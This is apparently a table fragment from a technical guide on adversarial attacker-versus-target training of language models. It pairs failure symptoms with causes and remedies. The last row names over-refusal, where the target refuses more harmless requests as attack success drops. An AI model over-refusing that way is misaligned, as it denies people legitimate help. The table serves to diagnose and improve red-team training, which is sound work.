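| Success stays near 0% or 100%, and rewards within a group are equal | Disengagement | Update schedule, strength of each side |
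| Both roles improve little against saved copies of each other, and their gradients conflict | Interference between roles | Shared weights |
| Resistance improves only in the areas used for training | Training tasks are too narrow | Variety of attacks and domains |
| Attack success falls while refusals of harmless requests rise | Over-refusal | Target's rewards, share of harmless requests |
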